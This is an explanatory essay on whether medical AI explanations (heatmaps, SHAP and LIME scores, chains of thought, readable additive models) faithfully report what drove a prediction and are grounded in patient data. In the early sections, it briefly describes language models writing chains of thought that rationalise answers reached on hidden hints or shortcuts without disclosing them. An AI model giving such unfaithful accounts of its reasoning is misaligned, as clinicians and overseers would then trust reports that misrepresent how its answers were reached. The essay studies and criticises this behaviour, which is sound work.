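# Faithful and Grounded Explanations from Medical AI

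## What faithful and grounded mean for a medical explanation

An explanation from a medical AI system is anything the system displays to account for its answer, such as a coloured patch over part of an X-ray, a ranked list of blood results, a page of written reasoning or a reference to a journal article. The explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the answer, and grounded if its claims are supported by the patient's record and by medical knowledge. An explanation can be either one without the other, and a reader usually cannot tell which by looking at it.

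Liu, Chen and Ko (2026), in *From principles to practice*, divide clinical AI into predictive and generative systems. A predictive system returns a probability, a class or a risk level. One used during dialysis at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan recalculates every 15 minutes the chance that the patient's systolic blood pressure will fall below 90 mmHg in the next hour. It shows how much each input contributed next to the estimate. Image-reading systems, which make up most of the AI devices authorised in the US, are mostly predictive too. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025. Of the 792 authorised in the last three years, 77.5% were for radiology.

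Generative systems produce content such as draft notes, summaries and answers to questions. Those that produce text use a language model, which developers train to continue text. This training enables it to answer medical questions and write explanations. A vision-language model also takes images as input, so a doctor can give it a chest X-ray and ask for a report. More than 80% of the physicians who answered the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI in their work, and nearly 40% use it to summarize research and standards of care. Yam reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) that patients also use chatbots to help diagnose themselves or to learn more about what a doctor has told them.

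Many language models write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before or with the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes down the Pythagorean theorem, calculates that the third side is 13 cm, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. A medical chain of thought similarly goes from symptoms and test results to a diagnosis. It looks like a transcript of how the model reached its answer, but people have to test whether it is one.

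Other explanations are not text. Feature attribution scores each input, or each region of an image, by how much it contributed to the output. Drawing these scores over the image makes a heatmap. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA (2026), lists several more forms, including examples of similar inputs, confidence ratings and counterfactuals, which show how the input would have to differ for the model to class it differently. Explanations can also use clinical concepts, which are named findings or anatomical structures, such as an effusion (fluid around the lung) or the outline of the heart.

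Many of these explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate step produces them after the model has made its prediction. In a review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) points out that post-hoc explanations approximate the model's computation without reproducing it, that a small change to the input can alter them, and that two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

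### Faithful, plausible and grounded

A faithful explanation correctly reports what drove the model's output. A plausible explanation convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) takes these terms from earlier work and argues for defining and testing the two properties separately, because many papers on language software did not distinguish them. One of its examples is a text generator that developers add to a model and train on explanations written by people. The generator learns what a good explanation sounds like, but its training does not guarantee that the text matches the model's actual decision.

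Nobody can therefore judge an explanation's faithfulness just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also rule out scoring explanations against human-provided answers, because those answers show what a model ought to do, and a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction may look nothing like them. Sánchez prefers models that are interpretable by design to post-hoc rationales. Jacovi and Goldberg are wary even of these models, since the claim that a model is interpretable by design needs the same tests as any other.

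Barez and colleagues propose four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must affect the answer, so replacing a step with its negation should change the answer. The answer must depend on the written steps and not on something they omit. In the triangle example, a false hint in the prompt that the sides add up to 32 cm may lead the model to answer 32 without mentioning the hint. The text is then a rationalisation, a written justification for an answer reached on other grounds. The account must also be complete, which means disclosing every critical cause, though not every internal computation.

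Their remaining condition, that the reasoning be sound, fits poorly with the others. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason incorrectly, yet they count all four conditions as jointly necessary. Leaving soundness out seems cleaner. If a model relied on a bad reason, an explanation that reports that reason is faithful, and it would be useful to an auditor.

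Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Because an explanation only approximates what the model did, it loses information, and almost any method will fail on some input. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" for this reason. They want researchers to ask how faithful a method is for a given model or type of case.

An explanation is grounded if its claims are supported by the patient's data, established medical knowledge or a cited source. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) applies this to written answers by separating documented findings, clinically defensible inferences and general medical knowledge. "Temperature 38.9 °C" must be recorded in the chart. "Probably bacterial" may go beyond the chart if a clinician could defend it and the wording shows that it is an inference. "Pneumonia often causes fever"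 needs support only from general medical knowledge. A finding that fits the case but that nobody recorded is ungrounded, such as crackling sounds in the lungs of a patient whose chest nobody listened to. A cited source may support a claim even if the model didn't rely on it.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. Lago and colleagues use "plausibility" for how well an explanation matches human experts' labels, for instance whether a pneumonia heatmap highlights the part of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of disease. That is closer to groundedness than to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by the term, so someone who reads both papers can easily mistake a measure of one for a measure of the other.

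### One pneumonia case, four explanations

Suppose a 70-year-old arrives in an emergency department with a cough and a temperature of 38.9 °C. The chest X-ray shows an opacity (a white patch) in the lower right lung and a small letter code in the corner. The code is there because staff used the portable machine, which they wheel to patients too ill to walk to radiology. An AI system returns "pneumonia, 88%", and the patient does have pneumonia. This invented case varies only in what drove the system's output and what the clinician reads.

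| What drove the output | Explanation on the screen | Faithful? | Grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opacity | "Opacity in the lower right lung, typical of pneumonia" | Yes | Yes |
| The letter code | "The letter code in the corner points to pneumonia" | Yes | No |
| The letter code | "Opacity in the lower right lung, typical of pneumonia" | No | Yes |
| The letter code | "Fluid around the left lung, which supports pneumonia" (there is none) | No | No |

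The same sentence about the opacity appears in both cases. It describes the patient correctly both times but the model correctly only once. Readers can't tell the cases apart from the wording, but they can by looking at the system's results for other patients. If the letter code drives the output, the system will tend to report pneumonia in a patient with clear lungs who was imaged at the bedside, and it may miss pneumonia in someone with the same opacity who walked to radiology. A clinician who believed the explanation would not expect either error.

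Although the sentence about the letter code has no medical value, it is a useful warning about the model. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, in which an explanation highlights patient information in the background of an image. That explanation would match a tumour outline badly but still describe a flawed classifier correctly. Given that example, their recommended order of testing is odd. They check agreement with experts before faithfulness, and only explanations that pass both go on to doctors, so a method could fail the first test because it exposed a shortcut. The order makes sense for choosing what to show a busy radiologist, and clinicians are their intended audience. But someone deciding whether the model is fit to use at all should test faithfulness first.

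An explanation can also be faithful but ungrounded when the model has simply misread the image. The model may have mistaken a skin fold for an opacity, and the heatmap may correctly mark the fold as the region that drove the output, even though the fold is not an opacity.

### Why specialised medicine makes this harder

Few readers can check the content of a medical explanation. Sánchez suggests that a flagged region on a mammogram is easy to verify because the radiologist can look at it, whereas checking an open-ended diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. A family doctor would struggle to check a page of text about a rare metabolic disorder, and a patient would struggle more. Nearly half of the physicians in the American Medical Association survey would never want patients to use AI to interpret radiology or pathology results. Readers who cannot check the content have to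 judge it mostly by how good it sounds, and Liu and colleagues warn that generated prose may seem medically coherent while leaving out some of the facts it needs.

Findings also tend to occur together. In the invented case, the fever, cough and opacity all point to pneumonia, and a raised white cell count would too. A model could rely on one of these while its explanation lists the other three, and the explanation would still agree with medical textbooks. This overlap makes explanations harder to test. Heatmaps rest on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest, which is less plausible when findings are redundant. If deleting the fever from the record doesn't change the answer, the fever may never have mattered, or the opacity may have been enough to produce the answer on its own.

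*Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) discusses the idea of a "web of causation", in which genetic, environmental, social and behavioural factors interact to produce a disease. An explanation that names a single factor can be correct and still leave out most of the factors a doctor might act on.

A model may also rely on shortcuts, which are patterns in the data that predict the label without being signs of the disease. The letter code is one example. Very ill patients get the portable machine, and if very ill patients more often have pneumonia, a model that picks up the code will score well at any hospital with the same practices. That score can be mistaken for medical skill, especially when the model also gives a fluent rationale. As Barez and colleagues note, a chain of thought may justify a medical recommendation and leave out the spurious correlation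 behind it. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), a paper on clinical decision support, treats faithfulness separately from accuracy and names over-trust by clinicians as a possible result of confusing the two.

Not everyone agrees that medicine needs explanations from its tools. Mattioli and Pelillo discuss the philosopher Alex London, who argues that doctors often do well relying on associations that have held up empirically, without a robust causal model of why they hold, and that accuracy should therefore come first. They contrast his view with those of Christian Herzog, and of Florian Boge and Axel Mosig, who hold that trust also requires justification and accountability. Even if London's argument succeeds, it only supports using a well-validated model with no explanation, not one with a false explanation. Mattioli and Pelillo think that plausible but unfaithful explanations are a source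 of misplaced confidence.

### From importance scores to tests

Explanations have changed along with the models. For predictive models, researchers developed importance scores, some based on Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing credit. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from a medical note, where the word "no" contributed most to a prediction of no abnormality. That is informative about the classifier but not much of a medical argument. Language models then brought explanations in full sentences. Among the recent chain-of-thought papers that Barez and colleagues sampled, 14 of the 35 on medical AI based central claims on treating this text as a view into the model. Yet *Explainability of Large Language Models* concludes that asking a language model to explain itself does not ensure a faithful explanation. Some researchers therefore change the input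 and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Others tie the explanation to something outside the model, such as clinical concepts or documents. Liu and colleagues argue that for generated text, a traceable source is often more useful than an importance score.

There are three kinds of tests for explanations. An interventional test changes the input or the written reasoning and checks whether the output changes. The change can be an ablation, which removes a part, or a counterfactual edit, which makes a realistic change such as erasing the opacity from the X-ray. A comparison test checks the explanation against an expert's judgement or a source, sometimes claim by claim, as in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026). A reader study compares how clinicians judge cases with and without AI help.

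Of these, only intervention tests faithfulness directly. Jiang and colleagues state that a high score on their rubric reflects the quality of the written reasoning, and that testing whether that reasoning produced the answer requires a separate, interventional design. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about checklists in general. The way to test groundedness is to compare explanations with experts and sources.

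An explanation can improve clinicians' decisions without being faithful or grounded. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional heatmap that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would find highlighted content words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they would trust the model more often when it was right and make better decisions. The heatmap would still not show which words the model had used.

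## Pneumonia risk models and attribution scores

In the mid-1990s, a US project called Cost-Effective HealthCare tried to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Its most accurate models were neural networks, whose calculations are too complex for a person to follow. The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that this program learned a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

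The data did contain this pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without it, they would have been at much higher risk. If a hospital had used a model to send them home because of their good results, they would have lost the care that produced those results.

The team reasoned that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had found. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get aggressive treatment for pneumonia, and a network might then recommend not admitting them. So the team used logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted inputs. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but anyone could see the weight on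 asthma and change it.

Testing for accuracy would not have exposed the problem. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe the rule learner and its data, which came only from patients admitted to 78 hospitals. One of their rule sets labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of these died, about the 1% that the project's clinicians would accept. But Ambrosino and colleagues warn that using the data this way assumes that patients who rarely die in hospital would do as well at home. That assumption is false for asthma, and the test patients can't reveal this because they were all treated in hospital too.

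### A model that clinicians can read and edit

Caruana and colleagues went back to the same records two decades later with a generalised additive model. The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and described each with 46 features, including age, asthma, blood tests and X-ray findings. The model has this form:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The baseline β₀ is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one feature, such as age, into a number of risk points, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case with no pairs and only straight lines for curves. The points are on a log-odds scale, where a total of about −2.2 means a 10% risk and one more point raises that to about 23%. The training procedure fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how much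 they improve the fit. Here it kept ten.

The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Can people read it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | Yes | 0.854 |
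| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.857 |

These gaps are small, and the comparison is a little unfair to logistic regression. Medical experts had divided its continuous measurements into bands (ten for age), and the additive model itself lost about 0.01 when it had to use the same bands. The table also has no neural network, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, reports that the additive model matched the best networks from the 1990s. Still, nothing here suggests that choosing the readable model reduces accuracy.

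Each term is a graph, so a clinician can inspect the terms one by one. The asthma graph showed the old pattern, with asthma lowering the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues describe how to repair this by deleting the term or redrawing the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not shift the predictions up or down overall. The graphs also revealed suspicious patterns that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart rate graph had an odd shape, which led the researchers to discover that all heart rates between 40 and 120 had been coded as zero, meaning normal.

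Clinicians can see the error without knowing the right value, though. Deleting the asthma term treats these patients as average, which still underestimates their risk, and the accuracy of a redrawn graph depends on the clinician's estimate. Removing the feature and retraining the model could be worse. Caruana and colleagues note that the remaining graphs change when a correlated feature is removed, so the model might learn the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease.

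The graphs are unusually faithful because they are the model's calculation. Anyone can read off a patient's points, add them up and get the model's prediction. This becomes harder as models grow. The same paper describes a second additive model, for hospital readmission, with more than 4,000 terms. For each of three example patients, the paper shows the six terms that added most to the risk, which are correct but make up a small part of the sum.

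### How LIME and Shapley values work

A neural network has no such graphs to show. Researchers therefore developed post-hoc methods that treat the model as a sealed box, change its inputs and record what happens to the output. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, works like this:

1. Describe the patient as a list of parts that can be present or absent, such as "headache" or "sneezing".
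2. Make many altered copies of the patient, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its prediction.
4. Give more weight to the copies that most resemble the real patient.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum, limited to a few parts, to those predictions. Its weights are the explanation.

In the paper's medical example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. LIME's weighted sum only has to match the model for cases close to this patient. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that if the model behaves erratically even among those cases, no faithful explanation of this kind may exist. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits the model and showing the result to the user.

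Shapley values instead compare this patient's prediction with the average one. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of death without the patient's age or asthma status. The prediction is 18% with age alone, 7% with asthma alone, and 13% with both. The effect of each feature depends on which one the model receives first, so the method averages each feature's effect over both orders.

| Order | Age | Asthma |
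|---|---|---|
| Age first | 10% to 18%: +8 | 18% to 13%: −5 |
| Asthma first | 7% to 13%: +6 | 10% to 7%: −3 |
| Average | +7 | −4 |

The scores account for the whole difference, since 10 + 7 − 4 = 13. With more features, the score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features, S runs over every group of features that leaves out i, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the group S comes before i. In the example it is always one half.

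In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) grouped this calculation with LIME and several other methods under the name SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with a certain set of properties. These include that the scores add up to the prediction, and that a feature's score cannot fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The 46 pneumonia features form about 70 trillion groups, so programs estimate the scores from a sample of these groups. One estimator, Kernel SHAP, uses LIME's weighted fit with weights chosen so that the result approximates Shapley values.

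SHAP is now common in medical research. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, write that people often consider it the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions. The asthma score of −4 is faithful, because the model does lower its estimate when asthma is included in the patient's data. But the score is dangerous as medical advice, and the calculation cannot reveal this because it involves only the model. To see the danger, someone has to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, or that these hospitals sent patients with both to intensive care. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn that the scores describe associations the model has learned and may reflect unmeasured factors.

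Attribution scores would still have helped the 1990s project. If the team had plotted the asthma score for every patient, they would probably have seen the pattern in the neural networks, and they could have checked the other 45 features for similar surprises. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to make this kind of discovery in a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. The scores don't provide a way to fix the model, however. Someone with a neural network has to retrain it and check again, instead of redrawing one graph as they could with an additive model.

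### Where attribution scores fail

Every Shapley calculation needs a prediction for a patient with some features unknown, but most models cannot run with missing values, so the program has to fill them in. It can take the values at random from other patients, or only from patients who resemble this one in the known features, and the choice can change the answer. According to Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two methods give the same answer only when the features are statistically independent, and medical findings rarely are.

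A model might use asthma and ignore wheezing, in a population where everyone with asthma wheezes and nobody else does. Suppose its average prediction is 10%, and its prediction for patients with asthma is 7%. If the program fills gaps from similar patients, learning that someone wheezes lowers the expected prediction to 7%, exactly as learning about the asthma does. Each feature then gets −1.5 points, even though the model doesn't use wheezing. If the program fills gaps at random, it faithfully gives asthma −3 and wheezing 0.

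However, random filling creates patients who could not exist. It may give a 20-year-old the medical history of a nursing home resident or, in the population just described, combine asthma with no wheezing. The model was not trained on anyone like that, so its prediction for them may be close to arbitrary, yet it counts towards the score. LIME's altered copies can have the same defect. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the first approach, filling from similar patients, but offer assuming independence as an optional shortcut because it makes the calculation much easier. A clinician cannot tell from a bar chart of scores which approach the software used.

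Different attribution methods can also give different scores for the same prediction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets, none of them medical. One dataset covered criminal defendants scored by COMPAS, a US tool for predicting reoffending, and had only seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was worse on news text, which has many more features. On photographs, though, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

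Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into such disagreements at work. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, most either used a rule of thumb, such as favouring one method, or did not know what to do. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found the same problem in loan data. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features, but SHAP ranked LIME's top feature eleventh.

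The way a number is stored can change the explanation of a prediction. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) grouped ages into bands while holding the classifier fixed. Depending on the set-up, between 45% and 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP scores with no change in the predicted class. The ranking of the features hardly changed, which suggests that it is more reliable than the size of their scores. LIME's scores changed less than SHAP's on Patel's normalised measure, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent when Patel reran the method.

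Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting methods is correct is usually a mistake, because every method rests on its own assumptions. That seems right mathematically. LIME describes how the model behaves around a given patient and SHAP compares the patient with an average, so both can be accurate and still differ. Sarpong and Commey want researchers to publish the assumptions along with the scores. This would help other researchers, but a doctor in an emergency department seems unlikely to use the published assumptions.

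### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks hospitals and courts should avoid the problem altogether. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that an explanation of a black box (a model too complicated or too secret for people to inspect) must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

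A simple model fitted to another model's predictions can also match them and give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history. The wheezing example shows the same problem, but the stakes are much higher with COMPAS.

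Rudin disputes the usual defence of black boxes, which is that they are more accurate. She calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful measurements such as age and blood pressure. She argues that many different models often perform about equally well on a limited dataset, and that a large collection of good models probably includes a readable one. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs as well. A weaker version of the rule would require sellers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

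The pneumonia and readmission results both fit her claim about accuracy well. The readmission model scored 0.7833, against 0.7835 for boosted trees. Her argument about fidelity is less convincing as a reason to distrust the model than as a reason to distrust the explanation. Hospitals can test a model against patient outcomes even if they distrust its explanations, and Alex London's case for putting accuracy first rests on that kind of evidence. But the asthma rule would have passed such a test on hospital records and failed only in a trial that sent patients home, so reading the model's terms was the safer check in this case.

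The main reply to Rudin is that some tasks have no inputs that a person can interpret. An additive model of a chest X-ray would need a curve for every pixel, and the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a radiologist. Rudin accepts that a short list of pixels would make no sense, and instead proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with typical parts of training images and adds up the similarities. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the bird's head and throat resemble those in training images of that species. Such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. But the measure of similarity is also learned, so the user can see that the network treats two patches as alike, but not why. Other developers make the network identify clinical findings before it makes a prediction. Many keep the black box and explain its output afterwards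 with heatmaps, and some researchers argue that post-hoc explanations help clinicians despite their flaws.

### Explanations that guarantee the prediction

An abductive explanation is a set of the patient's feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other values are, and that would lose this guarantee if any value were removed. Abductive explanations avoid LIME's sampling and the averaging in Shapley values. Suppose a model labels a patient high risk if at least two of these hold: age over 85, low blood pressure and fast breathing. A patient with all three has three abductive explanations, one for each pair. To find an explanation, a program starts with all of the patient's values and removes them one at a time. After each removal, it searches for a possible patient who shares the remaining values but gets a different prediction. If it finds one, it puts the removed value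 back.

*Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning* (Sonna and Grastien, 2026) uses this to check models against critical symptoms, meaning findings that are enough on their own for a clinician to make the diagnosis. For each patient with the critical symptoms, the program first checks that the model makes the diagnosis, then looks for an abductive explanation that leaves those symptoms out. If it finds one, the model could have reached the diagnosis without them, and the case counts as misaligned.

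Sonna and Grastien tested three simple classifiers on public datasets for breast cancer and heart disease. No classifier missed a diagnosis in a critical case. On breast cancer, however, even the best classifier relied on the critical findings as required in only about 14% of cases, while on heart disease the classifiers failed to do so in only about 6% to 14% of cases. The requirement is very strict, because a model fails it by having a second sufficient reason for a correct diagnosis, which is hardly a fault when several findings support the same diagnosis. Sonna and Grastien recognise this and propose a looser version, in which one explanation containing the critical findings is enough.

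A bigger weakness is that no clinician supplied the critical findings. Sonna and Grastien searched the data for combinations that occurred only in patients with a positive diagnosis. For breast cancer, the search returned a low texture score together with few concave points, which are dents in the outline of the cell nuclei. Irregular nuclei are a sign of malignancy, so this rule is backwards. The labels were probably reversed, because the paper counts 357 positive cases, which is the number of benign tumours in the public dataset. The percentages therefore illustrate the method but don't measure how closely these models follow clinical reasoning. A pathologist would probably have spotted the error on reading the rule, much as doctors did with asthma.

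## Heatmaps on chest X-rays

The warmest colours of a chest X-ray heatmap usually mark the regions that contributed most to the output. Many large vendors of chest X-ray software already show users where a suspected finding is, as Saporta, Gui and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2021).

### How three methods make a heatmap

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks, which slide many small pattern detectors across an image. In the last convolutional layer, each detector produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where its pattern occurs. The grid was 14 by 14 in two widely used networks. To explain a pneumonia score y, Grad-CAM works like this:

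1. For each feature map Aᵏ, calculate how fast y would rise if each number in the grid rose slightly. This rate is the gradient.
2. Average the gradients over the grid's Z cells to get one weight per map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
3. Multiply each map by its weight, add the maps together and replace negative totals with zero: heatmap = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Stretch the grid to the size of the X-ray.

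A Grad-CAM heatmap can misrepresent how the network reached its prediction. Grad-CAM replaces negative totals with zero, which hides evidence against pneumonia, and stretches the grid to the size of the X-ray, which makes the heatmap blurry. It also uses one weight for each whole feature map, which is an approximation.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, scores the pixels themselves. A gradient taken only at the finished image can mislead, because a network's output may level off. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though this input accounts for the whole output. Integrated gradients therefore starts from a baseline image x′, usually all black, and brightens it in small steps until it becomes the X-ray x. It adds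 up the gradients along the way:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the X-ray. The pixel scores add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the X-ray and the baseline, much as Shapley values add up to the difference between a patient's prediction and the average. But with a black baseline, the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives every black pixel in the X-ray a score of zero, however the network uses it. This is awkward because air looks dark on an X-ray, and some findings consist of air, such as a pneumothorax, in which air collects around a collapsed lung.

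Occlusion produces a heatmap without using gradients. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square over an image and recorded the classifier's output at each position, to find out whether the model was identifying an object or relying on its surroundings. The heatmap is warmest where covering the image lowers the output most. This directly measures the effect of hiding part of the image, but the grey square also makes the image unlike anything in the training data. Occlusion can also miss redundant evidence. If a patient has pneumonia in both lungs, for example, covering either opacity may leave the answer unchanged.

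### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

Early tests on chest X-rays checked whether heatmaps marked the same places as experts. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight heatmap methods on two public datasets, one with outlines of pneumothorax and the other with boxes around pneumonia. They treated each pixel's score as a prediction of whether the pixel lay inside the expert's region, and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For comparison, they averaged the expert regions from the training and validation images and used the result as the "heatmap" for every patient. They also trained separate networks to locate the findings.

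| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average expert region, same for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the finding | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI did significantly better than the average region, which does not depend on the patient's X-ray. XRAI builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions instead of single pixels. Arun and colleagues recommend a trained detector to anyone who wants to locate a finding. This is sensible, although a separate detector's output does not explain the classifier.

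Another of their tests comes closer to measuring faithfulness. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until none of its training remained. A heatmap that describes the model should then change completely. A method passed if its maps from before and after differed at least as much as its maps of two different X-rays. Grad-CAM passed on both datasets. XRAI failed on both, although it had agreed best with the radiologists. Much of the shape of its maps must come from the X-ray itself, but some depends on training, since the maps matched the radiologists better with the trained network than with the random one. For two other methods, the random network's maps matched the pneumonia boxes better than the trained network's did. Passing is only a minimum requirement, because a map can depend on the model's weights and still mark the wrong region.

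Arun and colleagues also compared the maps from two training runs of the same classifier, and from two different network designs. Most methods gave inconsistent maps. I would not count this heavily against the methods, because two equally accurate classifiers can rely on different parts of the image, and their maps could then differ and both be faithful.

Saporta and colleagues added a comparison with human performance. They ran seven heatmap methods on networks trained to recognise ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings. The main measure was intersection over union, the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. Radiologists do not agree perfectly on this measure either, and their highest average was 0.72, for an enlarged heart.

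Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods, but its overlap was about a quarter worse than the radiologists' on average. It was 76% worse for lung lesions but 56% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Results were worst for findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and the coarse grid is a likely reason. When Grad-CAM stretches 14 cells across an image 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 140 pixels across, far wider than a thin tube. The network recognised support devices very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the overlap for them was only 0.163, and the heatmap's hottest point fell on the device in only 36% of cases.

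These scores measure agreement with an expert, not faithfulness. In the invented pneumonia case, a faithful heatmap would highlight the letter code and have no overlap with the radiologist's outline. Arun and colleagues give a more clinical example, the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax. A tube in the image suggests the diagnosis, but much of it may lie outside the outline. If a classifier relied on tubes, a faithful heatmap would score lower for highlighting them.

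Saporta and colleagues note that a low score can mean that the model is wrong, that the heatmap misrepresents the model, or both. They conclude that people should not use heatmaps to judge whether a model relies on the right region. Sundararajan and colleagues had earlier found the same problem with photographs, where the leaf under a butterfly may contribute to the prediction along with the butterfly. They could not find an experiment that separated the model's errors from those of the explanation method, so they chose their method for its mathematical properties.

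Researchers can also test, without a radiologist, whether the highlighted parts are enough to produce the prediction. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* keeps only the highest-scoring parts of a chest X-ray and records the prediction as the share of the image increases. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, lower than a random mask at 0.683, although its maps had looked more focused to the researchers. The paper advises caution with this measure because it conflicts with their visual analysis. That is a weak reason, since a map can look convincing without being faithful. A better reason for caution is that an X-ray with most of its parts missing is unlike anything in the training data, which alone may change the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned about this kind of test.

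### Erasing the finding from the X-ray

Image-editing models can make more realistic changes. RadEdit takes an X-ray, a marked region and a short text such as "No pneumonia", and repaints the region to match the text. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used RadEdit to build MedGround-Bench, a set of cases in which a vision-language model demonstrably needed a known region of the image.

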